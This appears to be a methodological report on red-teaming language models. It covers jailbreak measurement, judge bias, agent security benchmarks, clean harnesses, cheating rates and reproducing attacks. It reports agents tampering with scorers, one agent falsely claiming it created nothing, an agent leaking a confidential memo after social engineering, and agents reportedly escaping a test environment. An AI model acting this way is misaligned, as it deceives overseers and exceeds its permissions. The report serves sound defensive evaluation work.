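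Some of Fable 5's advantage came from returning empty replies, which can't be harmful. It returned text in 56.1% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that received an answer, the success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Among the answered PAP attempts, Fable 5 was still much more robust, with a success rate of 0.7% compared with 3.1% for Opus 4.8. The success rate across all attempts is the better measure of what a user could obtain, while the rate among answered attempts shows how the model behaves when it answers.

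The panel reviewed only attempts that the scorer had flagged, so it couldn't find any successes the scorer missed. Franco also didn't have people check a large sample of the verdicts. In a small sample of replies by Fable 5.1 that all five judges had rated harmful, about a fifth opened like a refusal or a safety lesson but then supplied the harmful content. A judge that read only the opening would have misjudged these replies.

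### Judges related to the attacker or the target

The measured success rate could be too low if the judge comes from the target's family and is too lenient on the target's failures, or too high if it comes from the attacker's family and overrates the attacks. Earlier results give some support to both concerns. Claude judges mislabelled transcripts of a Claude model far more often than judges from other developers did, and J2 attackers overcounted their own successes.

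In Franco's revised panel, the Qwen judge showed no sign of favouring the attackers, which were also Qwen models. It accepted 66.0% of the apparent successes, and GPT-6 Astra Pro accepted 66.5%. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how many each judge should have accepted. The panel had no Claude judge, so we can't tell whether one would have been lenient towards Claude targets.

In Khandelwal's study, Llama 3.3 70B was both the main attacker and a judge, and the target was also a Llama model. The Llama judge passed only one of the target's answers, while each of the other judges passed three, so it was stricter than they were on a model from its own family. It may have been too ready to count its own attacks as successful, but a difference of two answers could easily be chance. GPT-4o mini had a similar conflict, since it took over as attacker on difficult prompts and settled disagreements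 between the judges.

To measure family bias properly, researchers would need human-labelled replies from several target families and judges from each of those families. They could then test whether each judge makes more errors in favour of its own family than the other judges do on the same replies. Until someone does this, a red team can choose judges from outside the attacker's and target's families and have people check a sample of the verdicts. For an ordinary jailbreak, it can also show the judge only the original request and the target's reply, to keep out the attacker's persuasive writing.

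### Checking what an agent did

An agent may say that it has sent a file when it hasn't, or send one without mentioning it, so *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) judges attacks by their effects rather than by the agent's reply. Its benchmark has 46 scenarios in ten existing applications, including an email assistant, a trading agent and an online shop. Each scenario specifies a security policy, a way for the attacker to break it, and limits on what the attacker may do. After the attack, a program checks the application's records for the violation.

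The program has to separate the agent's actions from everything else in the records. In the banking scenarios, the harness saves the state of the transaction records after the attacker has planted its material and before the agent starts work, so anything the attacker created during preparation isn't counted as the agent's action. In the online shop, one check looks for payments newly marked as refunded during a task that didn't authorise any refunds.

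Zhou and colleagues describe two trial attacks by Promptfoo, an automated red-teaming service. In the first, Promptfoo posed as a colleague and sent a coding agent ten messages to try to get a secret key. The agent ran some harmless login tests and reported the results, and Promptfoo used those results to justify further requests. A judge that rewarded cooperation might have counted this as progress or even success. The checking program found no copy of the key in any of the ten replies and recorded a failure.

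In the second trial, Promptfoo posed as an ordinary employee who wanted details from a confidential memo. The office agent refused at first, then accepted an invented claim that a manager had approved the request. It got the details from a second agent, which held the memo, and posted them in a group chat. The program found all three protected details in the records. The messages between the agents showed where the information came from, and the chat showed that it had reached someone who wasn't allowed to see it.

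GreyZone also separates failed attacks from runs that can't support a conclusion. If the attacker's message never reaches the agent, or the run times out, the result doesn't show that the agent resisted the attack. Suppose 20 of 100 runs end in a verified violation, 50 finish without one and 30 break down. The success rate is 20% of all runs but 29% of completed ones, so a red team should report all three counts. Even a completed run without a violation shows only that this attacker didn't succeed under these conditions.

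Checks on records can also miss violations, because a program finds only those it was written to detect. In the first trial, the coding agent refused to reveal the key but offered its length and part of its hash, a code computed from the key. A search for the key itself doesn't count that as a leak, so someone has to decide in advance whether it should. GreyZone also replaces some outside services with simulations, and its two trials are too few to show how Promptfoo compares with other attackers.

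## Clean harnesses and integrity checks

A judge can assess only the records it receives, so an attacker that can alter those records, or the program that reads them, can get credit for attacks that failed. Red teams guard against this with a clean harness, a fresh copy of the harness that the attacker has never been able to write to. They also run integrity checks, which test whether the attacker got its result within the rules and left the harness unaltered.

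### Why an attacker may claim successes it didn't earn

The US standards agency NIST points out that reinforcement learning can steer a model towards unintended solutions if the training tasks have loopholes. The model may then exploit loopholes in evaluations too.

A red team that trains its own attacker creates this incentive again. If an altered log earns the same reward as a real jailbreak and takes less work, training will favour altering the log. GPT-Red's harness removes part of the incentive by giving invalid attacks no reward. An attacker that learns to cheat can also start misbehaving in other ways. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

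In red teaming, the attacker model has to break the target's rules while obeying the harness's rules. The skills that help it get past a filter may also help it get past restrictions on its own tools.

A red team shouldn't treat an attacker's own account as evidence. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes an AI agent instructed to deceive a set of automatic checks. The agent changed the part of a program that prints the verdict, then stated in its final report that it had created nothing. An attacker can also be wrong without trying to deceive, for example by misreading a reply. Its report can still help a red team decide where to look.

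### How often models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of reward hacking in 20 models. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

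These are some of the published rates:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All the models in the table are closed. InternetUA reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI were also among the worst, though Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse. Open-weight models are often the most practical attackers for an outside red team, but they may also need the most checking.

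Open weights are unlikely to be the cause of high cheating rates, since the two highest rates belong to closed models. A model's developer doesn't reliably predict its rate either, because Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Gray Swan tested models on ordinary work, not attacks on other models, and fine-tuning a model to stop refusing might change how often it cheats. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's poor result gives no sign of favouritism.

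The nonprofit Center for AI Safety's CheatBench gives a different ranking. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek each scored 75%, and Grok scored 78%. OpenAI's models had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test, but if CheatBench included any of them, they must have cheated at least 39% of the time.

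Cheating rates also depend on how many opportunities to cheat a test contains. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an earlier test of 13 models, found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tested on AISI's cybersecurity evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests. A red team therefore needs to measure cheating on its own tasks.

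Cheating can also create a false difference between attackers from different families. Suppose one attacker is from the target's family, a second is from another family, and each breaks 5% of test cases. In the remaining cases, the first gets a false success 1% of the time and the second 20% of the time. Without integrity checks, their reported success rates would be about 6% and 24%. The second attacker would look four times as good, and the red team might conclude that choosing a different family had helped.

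### Counting the runs in which an attacker cheated

After finding a cheating run, a red team has to decide how to count it, and the choice can change the result greatly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

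The same choice affects an attack success rate, as it does with runs that break down, except that cheating runs can also pass as successes. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, of which 20 succeed within the rules, 30 involve cheating and 50 fail:

| Treatment of the 30 cheating attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 20% |
| Leave them out | 29% |
| Count them as successes | 50% |

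Counting attempts in which the attacker cheated as failures gives a cautious estimate of its success rate, since it might have succeeded honestly in some of them if cheating had been impossible. Leaving them out gives a fair estimate only if the attacker cheats equally often on easy and hard cases. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving them out removes its hardest cases and makes it look better than it is. Counting them as successes measures how well the attacker can beat the harness and the target combined, which is a poor measure of the target alone.

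The red team should choose a rule before the test and publish all three counts, so that readers can apply a different rule. It can then close the loophole and rerun the affected cases.

### The parts of a clean harness

Each attempt should start in a fresh environment, with files, databases and settings restored from a saved copy. Otherwise an attack may get credit for something an earlier one did. This is a particular risk with the assistants tested in *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which store instructions and memories and reload them for later tasks. An instruction that one attack plants in an assistant's memory could cause a failure several tests later. *AutoRedClaw* saves money by keeping one prepared container (an isolated software environment) for each kind of assistant and replacing only the files and web pages that a case needs. That works as long as nothing else carries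 over between cases.

The red team should also pin the versions and settings of the attacker, target and judge. A provider may update a model without changing its name, and the results would then mix data from two targets. If the provider offers no fixed version, the team can send the same ordinary prompts at the start and end of the test and compare the replies, though this could miss a small change.

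The attacker must not be able to write to the scoring code. *BoxBox* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this in a benchmark where agents try to make software run faster. When an agent submits its work, the harness copies the project into a separate container and scores it there. The scoring code and the held-out test data never enter the agent's workspace, so the agent can't read or change them.

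An attacker with internet access could look up answers or attack systems outside the test, so the harness should give it no network route out. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the target is a commercial model, the attacker still has to send it messages, but the red team can pass them through a relay that connects only to the target. The relay can also count queries and enforce the attacker's limit, so the team doesn't have to rely on the attacker's own count.

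The attacker also needs its own credentials, which should only let it query the target. The harness should keep the passwords for the judge, the logs and the target's settings under a different account. In Philipp's system, the protective tools ran under the same account as the agents they guarded. Philipp acknowledges that an agent could have changed both a protected file and the stored code for checking that file.

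Finally, the harness should log every message, tool call and verdict, from failed attempts as well as successful ones, in a place the attacker can't edit. Without the failures, nobody can calculate a success rate or tell whether the attacker ran 50 attempts and reported the best. If the attacker is a closed model, the logs may lack its private reasoning, so reviewers may be able to see what it did but not why.

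### How much isolation helps

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of separating the scoring code from the agent. They first tested whether existing benchmarks needed better protection by having three frontier models try to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of computer work. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%). On Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they could cheat on 47 of the 89 tasks.

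The researchers then protected the scoring by moving it into a separate container and copying across only the files the agent was supposed to produce. Next, they ran a loop in which one model searched for remaining loopholes and another repaired them. The searching model could read the scoring code but not change it. The harness accepted a repair only if a review found that it had not weakened the task, known honest solutions still passed, and a model with no special information could still solve the task.

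The relatively weak GPT-5.6-Luna made the repairs on Terminal Bench, and stronger models then tried to cheat. These are the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks:

| Share of attempts | Original scoring | Separate scoring | Separate scoring with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating succeeds, no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating succeeds, with published methods as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
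| Cheating succeeds, with the scoring code to read | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Model solves the task when asked normally | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The first three rows come from a model instructed to cheat, so they show how much opportunity remained, not how often a model would cheat on its own. Separation removed more than half of that opportunity when the attacker had no hints. It made almost no difference when the attacker could read the scoring code, where GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose from 82.4% to 89.9%. A harness should therefore prevent an attacker from reading the scoring code as well as from changing it. This is harder if the red team uses a public benchmark, since an attacker may have seen the code during training.

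One Terminal Bench task shows why separation wasn't enough. The agent had to repair scientific software, and the harness copied the agent's entire working folder into the new container, so any altered tests in it would replace the real ones. The first fix was to copy only the file the agent needed to change.

Repeated repairs worked better than a single large one. When the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task and repaired everything at once, Opus 5 could still cheat in 83.3% of attempts if it had the scoring code, compared with 63.1% after the repeated repairs. Without the three acceptance checks, the single repair lowered the rate to 72.5%, but it also blocked honest work, and the share of attempts that solved the task normally fell from 93.8% to 83.0%. A red team faces the same trade-off, because a harness that rejects real attacks makes the target look safer than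 it is.

GPT-5.6-Sol decided which attempts counted as cheating, including its own. The Opus 5 figures don't have that conflict of interest, but the judge still came from the same family as the model that made the repairs.

### What each integrity check can catch

A clean harness makes cheating harder, and integrity checks look for cheating and faults that remain. Each check addresses a different false claim:

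| Check | False claim it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare file hashes before and after | The attacker left the harness unchanged | Changes that the attacker reversed, and faults that were there from the start |
| Run the test with no attack | The attack caused the failure | Scoring faults that only an attack triggers |
| Run a known valid attack | The target resisted every attack | False successes |
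| Try held-out cases | The attack works beyond the cases used to develop it | Shortcuts that work on every case |
| Review the transcripts | The attacker followed the rules | Actions outside the record, and rule-breaking that looks ordinary |

A file's hash, or checksum, will almost certainly change if the file does. Philipp compared hashes to confirm that the installed programs and protected files were identical before and after each test attack. The red team has to store the original hashes where the attacker can't replace them.

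Runs with no attack should produce zero successes. A red team can do these runs against a dummy target that always refuses or against the real target. With the dummy, even one success means that the harness is faulty. With the real target, a success may instead mean that the target sometimes fails without being attacked. If 300 runs produce no successes, the team can be 95% confident that the true success rate without an attack is below about 1%. After only 30 such runs, the rate could still be nearly 10%.

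In Li and colleagues' AutoRedClaw, a program decides whether an attack worked by inspecting files and application records afterwards. For an attack meant to delete files, it checks whether the files still exist. If the set-up never created them, the program would report a success even without an attack, so running the test with no attack can reveal this fault. For attacks that plant instructions, the tests start with clean files and look for malicious content that appeared during the run. The user's ordinary task must also be possible without the malicious instructions, so that a broken task isn't mistaken for a successful attack.

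A known valid attack tests whether the harness misses successful attacks. The red team can build a dummy target that always fails in response to a certain harmless phrase, send that phrase and confirm that the harness records a success. Philipp describes a check that would have failed this test. It was supposed to compare files, but the file names were wrong, so it compared nothing and passed.

AutoRedClaw checks whole test cases before using them by running each one on OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, to see whether it is suitable. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the cases, over 30% produced effective attacks, for less than $0.10 per success. The rest may have failed because the assistant resisted or because the case itself didn't work, and a red team that skipped this check could mistake a broken case for resistance.

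Li and colleagues used the results to build a benchmark of 330 cases and ran it on four frontier models in seven agent harnesses. Attacks succeeded more than half the time against most of the model-harness pairs. Because the researchers checked cases for effectiveness, the benchmark may contain more successful attacks than an ordinary sample would. Its success rates are better for comparing systems than for estimating how often a typical attack works.

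Held-out cases expose attacks that fit only the examples used to develop them, as with the lucky starting points in *Claudini*. They did not expose GPT-5.5's repetition shortcut in the same project, because it also worked on new cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on programming problems. It found that a model judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, and that held-out tests improved detection only slightly.

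Transcripts are worth reviewing, even if a model does the first reading. People should then read the claimed successes that matter most and a random sample of failures, because a failed attempt to cheat may reveal a loophole that another attacker will use. Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, warned in IT Brew that training can inadvertently teach models to evade monitoring. A clean transcript is therefore weaker evidence that the attacker didn't cheat if it was trained against the same kind of reviewer.

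This preparation takes time. Before releasing their benchmark, Tan and colleagues had an agent test each task's scoring with invalid, incomplete and hard-coded solutions, while a person reviewed the results and asked for repairs. Preparing a task, including these tests, took an average of 9.1 hours and 12 exchanges between agent and person, or about 910 hours for 100 tasks, but only $11.35 per task in model costs. Red teams can save some of the effort by starting from known problems. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a checklist based on eight kinds of flaw that recur in agent benchmarks, and presents a system that uses coding agents to look for them.

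### Testing the checks themselves

An integrity check can have faults of its own. Philipp looked for them with seeded defects, which are deliberate faults that a good check should catch. The checks guarded a system in which AI agents write software together with mathematical proofs that it is correct. Philipp first tried to have agents attack the system freely, but their safety training made them refuse or stop, so the test used a fixed list of defects instead:

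| What the defect involved | Defects | Accepted before repairs | Accepted after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false proof | 5 | 0 | no repair needed |
| A faulty translation between two tools | 39 | 0 | no repair needed |
| A change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A hidden gap in a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A test that could never fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| A change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 | 0 |

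The programs that check proofs and translations accepted none of the 44 defects aimed at them, but the tools around them accepted 14 of the other 17. A red team might likewise spend most of its effort on the judge and overlook a simple script that copies the judge's verdict into a table.

The zeros in the last column show only that the repairs stop the defects on this list, because Philipp knew about those defects when designing the repairs. For example, Philipp's first repair to the code that prints the verdict protected only the functions that the original defect had changed. An outside reviewer then found two more defects that got past the repair, and Philipp had to protect the whole file to stop all three.

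Another fault was that the system didn't enforce a check that worked perfectly. Agents ran it only because they were instructed to. Philipp changed the system to refuse any update to a proof checker without a passing report for that exact version. A red team can similarly have its harness withhold a success rate until every integrity check has passed.

Nearly all the agents in Philipp's project used the same Claude model, including those that reviewed other agents' work. Philipp warns that separate sessions of one model can still make the same mistakes, and suggests using a second model family for one member of each pair. A red team could do the same in its own harness by having a model from another family write the seeded defects. An open-weight model might also do the attack work that Philipp's agents refused.

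## Independent reruns and what they can show

A clean harness can confirm that an attack succeeded once and within the rules, but not that it would succeed again, because model outputs are usually partly random and developers keep changing the systems around the models. In an independent rerun, someone other than the attacker repeats a claimed attack in a clean harness. What the rerun shows depends on which part of the attack they repeat.

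### Four kinds of repetition

| Repetition | What the red team does | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Sends the same input to the same target again | This input works at a certain rate |
| Fresh search | Runs the attacker again from the start | This attacker can find working inputs at a certain cost |
| Re-implementation | Writes the method anew from its description | The method works, not just one copy of its code |
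| New-version test | Tries the input or the method on a later version of the target | The weakness survived the update |

An input's success rate when replayed can differ greatly from the success rate of the search that found it. Suppose an input works in only 5% of replays, but the attacker finds a similar one every time it starts again. The input is unreliable, but the attacker can reliably find the target's weakness. Now suppose an input works in 90% of replays but came from a search that fails 99 times out of 100. The search method is weak, but anyone who obtains the input has a strong attack.

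In Franco's study of Claude models, a panel of new judges reread old replies. This kind of review can correct mistakes in judging harm, but only a rerun can show whether the same input would work a second time.

### Why a successful input can fail on replay

Suppose an attacker tries 200 inputs, and each has an independent 2% chance of succeeding. The probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

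The attacker reports an input that worked. If someone else replays it 20 times, the probability that it fails every time is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So even if the attacker is honest and the rerun is careful, their results will seem to contradict each other about two-thirds of the time. The original success is weak evidence of the input's reliability, because the attacker picked that input for having succeeded. The replays come after that choice, so luck in the search can't inflate their success rate, which is a fair estimate of how reliable the input is.

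Replays lose this advantage if the attacker uses them to choose which input to report. If the attacker replays all 200 inputs 20 times each and reports the best one, there is about a 76% chance that at least one input will succeed three or more times. That input would appear to work at least 15% of the time, although its true rate is still 2%. The red team therefore needs a new set of replays after making its final choice.

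Selection can also distort a comparison between attackers. If one attacker tries 1,000 inputs with a 2% chance each and another tries 50 inputs with a 40% chance each, both will average 20 successes. If the red team then replays every successful input once, on average fewer than one of the first attacker's will work again, compared with eight of the second's. An attacker from another family may look as good as one from the target's own family, or better, only because it submitted more inputs.

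Competitions select from many more attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least once. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, and even a success rate of one in 5,000 would have given a 98% chance of at least one failure. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models and is more informative than whether a model ever failed.

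A rare success can still be dangerous. Someone who can send an input with a 2% success rate 149 times has a 95% chance of at least one success, and at one cent per attempt this would cost $1.49. This may be impractical if the provider notices the repeated attempts or the attacker can't recognise a success. A 2% rate is also much less useful to an attacker who wants reliable answers to hundreds of questions than to one who needs to succeed only once to empty a bank account.

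Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes a severity scale on which a jailbreak that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores lower for "ease of weaponization" than one that works on the first or second try. This makes sense if a person has to do the retrying, but a short program can resend an input with almost no human effort. The number of retries is therefore a poor measure of that effort unless each one requires a new idea.

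### How many reruns are enough

If 20 replays all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. For n failures in a row, the upper limit is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An input with a success rate above this limit would fail all n times less than 5% of the time.

| Replays, all of them failures | Upper limit on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
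| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

If an input fails in all twenty replays, that is good evidence against a claim that it works 80% of the time, but almost no evidence against a claim that it works 2% of the time. A red team should therefore decide which success rate would matter before choosing the number of replays.

When an attack sometimes succeeds, the team can instead choose a margin of error. For a true rate p and a margin m on either side, the number of runs needed at 95% confidence is roughly:

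n = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / m)²

If the true rate is about 50%, the team needs 97 runs for a margin of ten percentage points and 385 for a margin of five. Halving the margin always takes about four times as many runs. If the rate is near 10%, a margin of five points takes only 139 runs, but the formula becomes unreliable when the team expects very few successes or failures.

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent. If the red team turns off the randomness in the target's replies, 20 replays may produce the same reply 20 times and provide no more evidence than one. Replays of a single input also can't show how well a method works on other requests. Suppose the method always works on half of all requests and never works on the other half. A team that tests ten requests 100 times each has 1,000 runs, but its margin of error for the success rate across all requests is still about 31 percentage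 points, the same as if it had tested each request once.

Nguyen and colleagues show how much a single run can miss. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one reply per request, none of their three judging methods found a success. In a separate experiment with 100 replies per request, at their software's default randomness setting, a Qwen3 judge found at least one success for 25 of the 50 requests. A keyword check found at least one for all 50, but some of the replies it counted were incoherent or irrelevant.

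### What makes a rerun independent

A rerun can repeat the original experiment's mistakes if the two have too much in common. Different people are less likely to stop when the results look favorable or leave out a bad batch. New code is unlikely to contain the same bug. A different judge may catch replies that the first one misread. Using a different machine and account removes the influence of saved memories, cached replies or special permissions. The account can matter a great deal, since Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards.

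The choice of judge alone can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A keyword check counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while the Qwen3 judge counted four (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A rerun by different people on a different machine, but with the same keyword check, would probably have seemed to confirm the 96.0%.

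If a rerun changes everything at once and the attack still works, its success probably does not depend on the original set-up, but if the attack fails, nobody can tell which change was responsible. A red team can avoid this problem by first replaying the attack with the original code and judge, then replacing one part at a time. It should also fix the number of runs in advance and, where possible, withhold the reported success rate from the people doing the rerun, who might otherwise keep adjusting their set-up until they match it.

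A fresh search can also use a different attacker. If attackers from two model families independently find the same weakness, the finding is less likely to depend on one attacker's particular way of searching. If only one finds it, the weakness may still be real, and researchers can check by replaying the successful inputs.

Some reruns fail because the target has changed. A provider can update the model silently or change the safeguards around it. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that any score taken with Fable 5's filters on describes a system that can change, because Anthropic can retune the filters at any time. Turning them off would make the test more stable, but the result would describe a system the public can't use. A later failure therefore doesn't refute an earlier success unless the developer has kept the old model and filters and lets someone test them together.

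If the prompts are withheld, an outsider who has only a description or a few screenshots can't replay the attack and has to search for a new one or re-implement the original. If that fails, the original claim may be false, or the outsider may have left out a detail that made the attack work.

### Rebuilding attacks from published papers

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the success rates of rebuilt attacks match the published ones. Their system, released in February 2026 and revised in July, turns jailbreak papers into working programs that all run in one harness. Gemini 3 Pro plans the program, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes it, and GPT-5.1 Codex checks it line by line against the plan. Rebuilding an attack took 28.2 minutes on average.

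The researchers rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 of them with the original code as a reference and eight from the paper alone. They then tested each one on the target that the original researchers had used, and matched the other settings and the judge as closely as they could. These are some of the results, including the largest gap in each direction:

| Attack | Reported ASR | Rebuilt ASR | Difference in percentage points |
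|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 |
| PAIR | 62.0% | 64.0% | +2.0 |
| TAP | 94.0% | 86.0% | −8.0 |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 |

Across all 30 attacks, the rebuilt versions' scores differed from the originals' by an average of 5.7 points. Some were higher and others lower, so the differences mostly cancel out in the overall average, which was only 0.26 points higher for the rebuilt versions. Eighteen attacks came within five points of the reported rate, and six differed from it by more than ten.

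A one-sided correction also raised the average. When an attack scored more than ten points below its reported rate, another AI agent looked for the cause and revised the program, and the researchers kept the revision only if it did at least as well. They did not correct attacks that scored too high. Without this step, the average would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below the published rates, judging by the gains they report for the six attacks that went through it.

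A rebuilt attack that outperforms the original isn't an exact reproduction either. The new version of SATA-MLM handled retries more reliably, which probably explains much of its 20-point gain. Chance may account for other gaps. If two tests each use 50 requests and the true success rate is 80%, their results could easily differ by ten points.

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks both from the papers alone and with the original code, and the code made a large difference. The average success rate was 66.5% from the papers and 86.3% with the code, compared with a reported 77.0%. The code raised the success rate of a method called GTA by 48.6 points and those of two simpler attacks by about five points each. The papers must have left out details that mattered, such as default settings and the exact format of a message. The researchers had chosen some of the five attacks because their rebuilt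 versions had done unusually well, so the 86.3% doesn't show that code generally lets a rebuilt attack beat the original.

A team that works from the code is less independent, because it may copy the code's mistakes. Working from the paper tests whether the description is complete. Doing both, as Fang and colleagues did for these five attacks, helps show whether a poor result comes from the idea or from a missing detail.

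The same project also tested all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same requests and GPT-4o judge. The rebuilt TAP had reached 86.0% against GPT-4o but scored 0% against GPT-5.1. JAIL-CON-CIT scored 100% against Qwen3-14B and 94% against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but 0% against GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI also developed. An attack's failure on a new model therefore doesn't cast doubt on its original result, and an attack that works on one of a developer's models may fail on another.

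CAISI reports that, in retests after its competition, attacks that had worked on robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that had worked on weaker models were less likely to work on robust ones. A red team that can run only a few tests on a new model version may therefore learn more by starting with the attacks that beat the most robust model it tested earlier.

### Claims that developers and institutes retested

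The retest with the largest consequences began when Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Amazon had first shared its findings with Anthropic, which said the government gave only verbal evidence.

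Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a first review on the day of the order. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique and said it exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It then spent about two weeks reviewing the full report with the government, Amazon and others.

This longer review confirmed the bypass but found it less serious than it had appeared, because it gave users little they couldn't get elsewhere. Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code showing how someone could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All the models it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

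Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. It says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but that judgement is about the safeguards as a whole and comes from Anthropic's account. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, gave the conclusion some outside support. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she says Fable was working as intended for cyberdefence. She also says Anthropic didn't pay her.

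Anthropic then trained a new filter and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence would take at least 299 attempts, even if the filter blocked them all, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't say how many it made. The figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report. Only a fresh search could show whether someone can find a way around the new filter.

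OpenAI's experience with AISI shows why the difference matters. According to a summary by Penligent, a security vendor, of the system card OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, AISI found universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced the specific attacks and blocked them. Reproducing them confirmed AISI's claims, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar attacks.

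The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards and OpenAI then updated them, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. Users therefore had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the updated safeguards worked.

Anthropic rejected another claim about Fable 5 almost entirely. Soon after the model's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and said they showed a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only public information. Fable 5 automatically routes some sensitive requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so someone could credit Opus 4.8's output to Fable 5 by mistake, although Anthropic didn't say this had happened.

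SecurityWeek mentions no independent rerun of Pliny's attack, so readers have only a public claim and the developer's denial. Screenshots can't settle the dispute. A log of which model produced each reply would resolve the first part, and an outside judge could assess the second.

### Disclosure and reproducibility

To replay an attack, an outsider needs its exact text, the target's settings and any rules for retrying. Publishing all of this makes a claim easy to check but may also help people misuse the attack, since a criminal needs the same information. If the red team publishes only a success rate, readers have to trust the team.

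Withholding an attack's code offers limited protection, since Fang and colleagues' agents built working attacks from papers alone, without a human programmer. The researchers acknowledge that their system could make known attacks easier to misuse. To keep an attack from spreading, a red team may also have to withhold parts of its description, which makes the attack harder for honest researchers to re-implement.

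The usual compromise is to send the full attack privately to the developer. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Zvi's *GPT 5.5* quotes OpenAI's announcement of a similar programme for universal jailbreaks, open to researchers whom OpenAI invites or who apply and are accepted. These programmes let the developer confirm and fix a problem before criminals learn of it, but the developer also decides whether a claim about its own product is valid.

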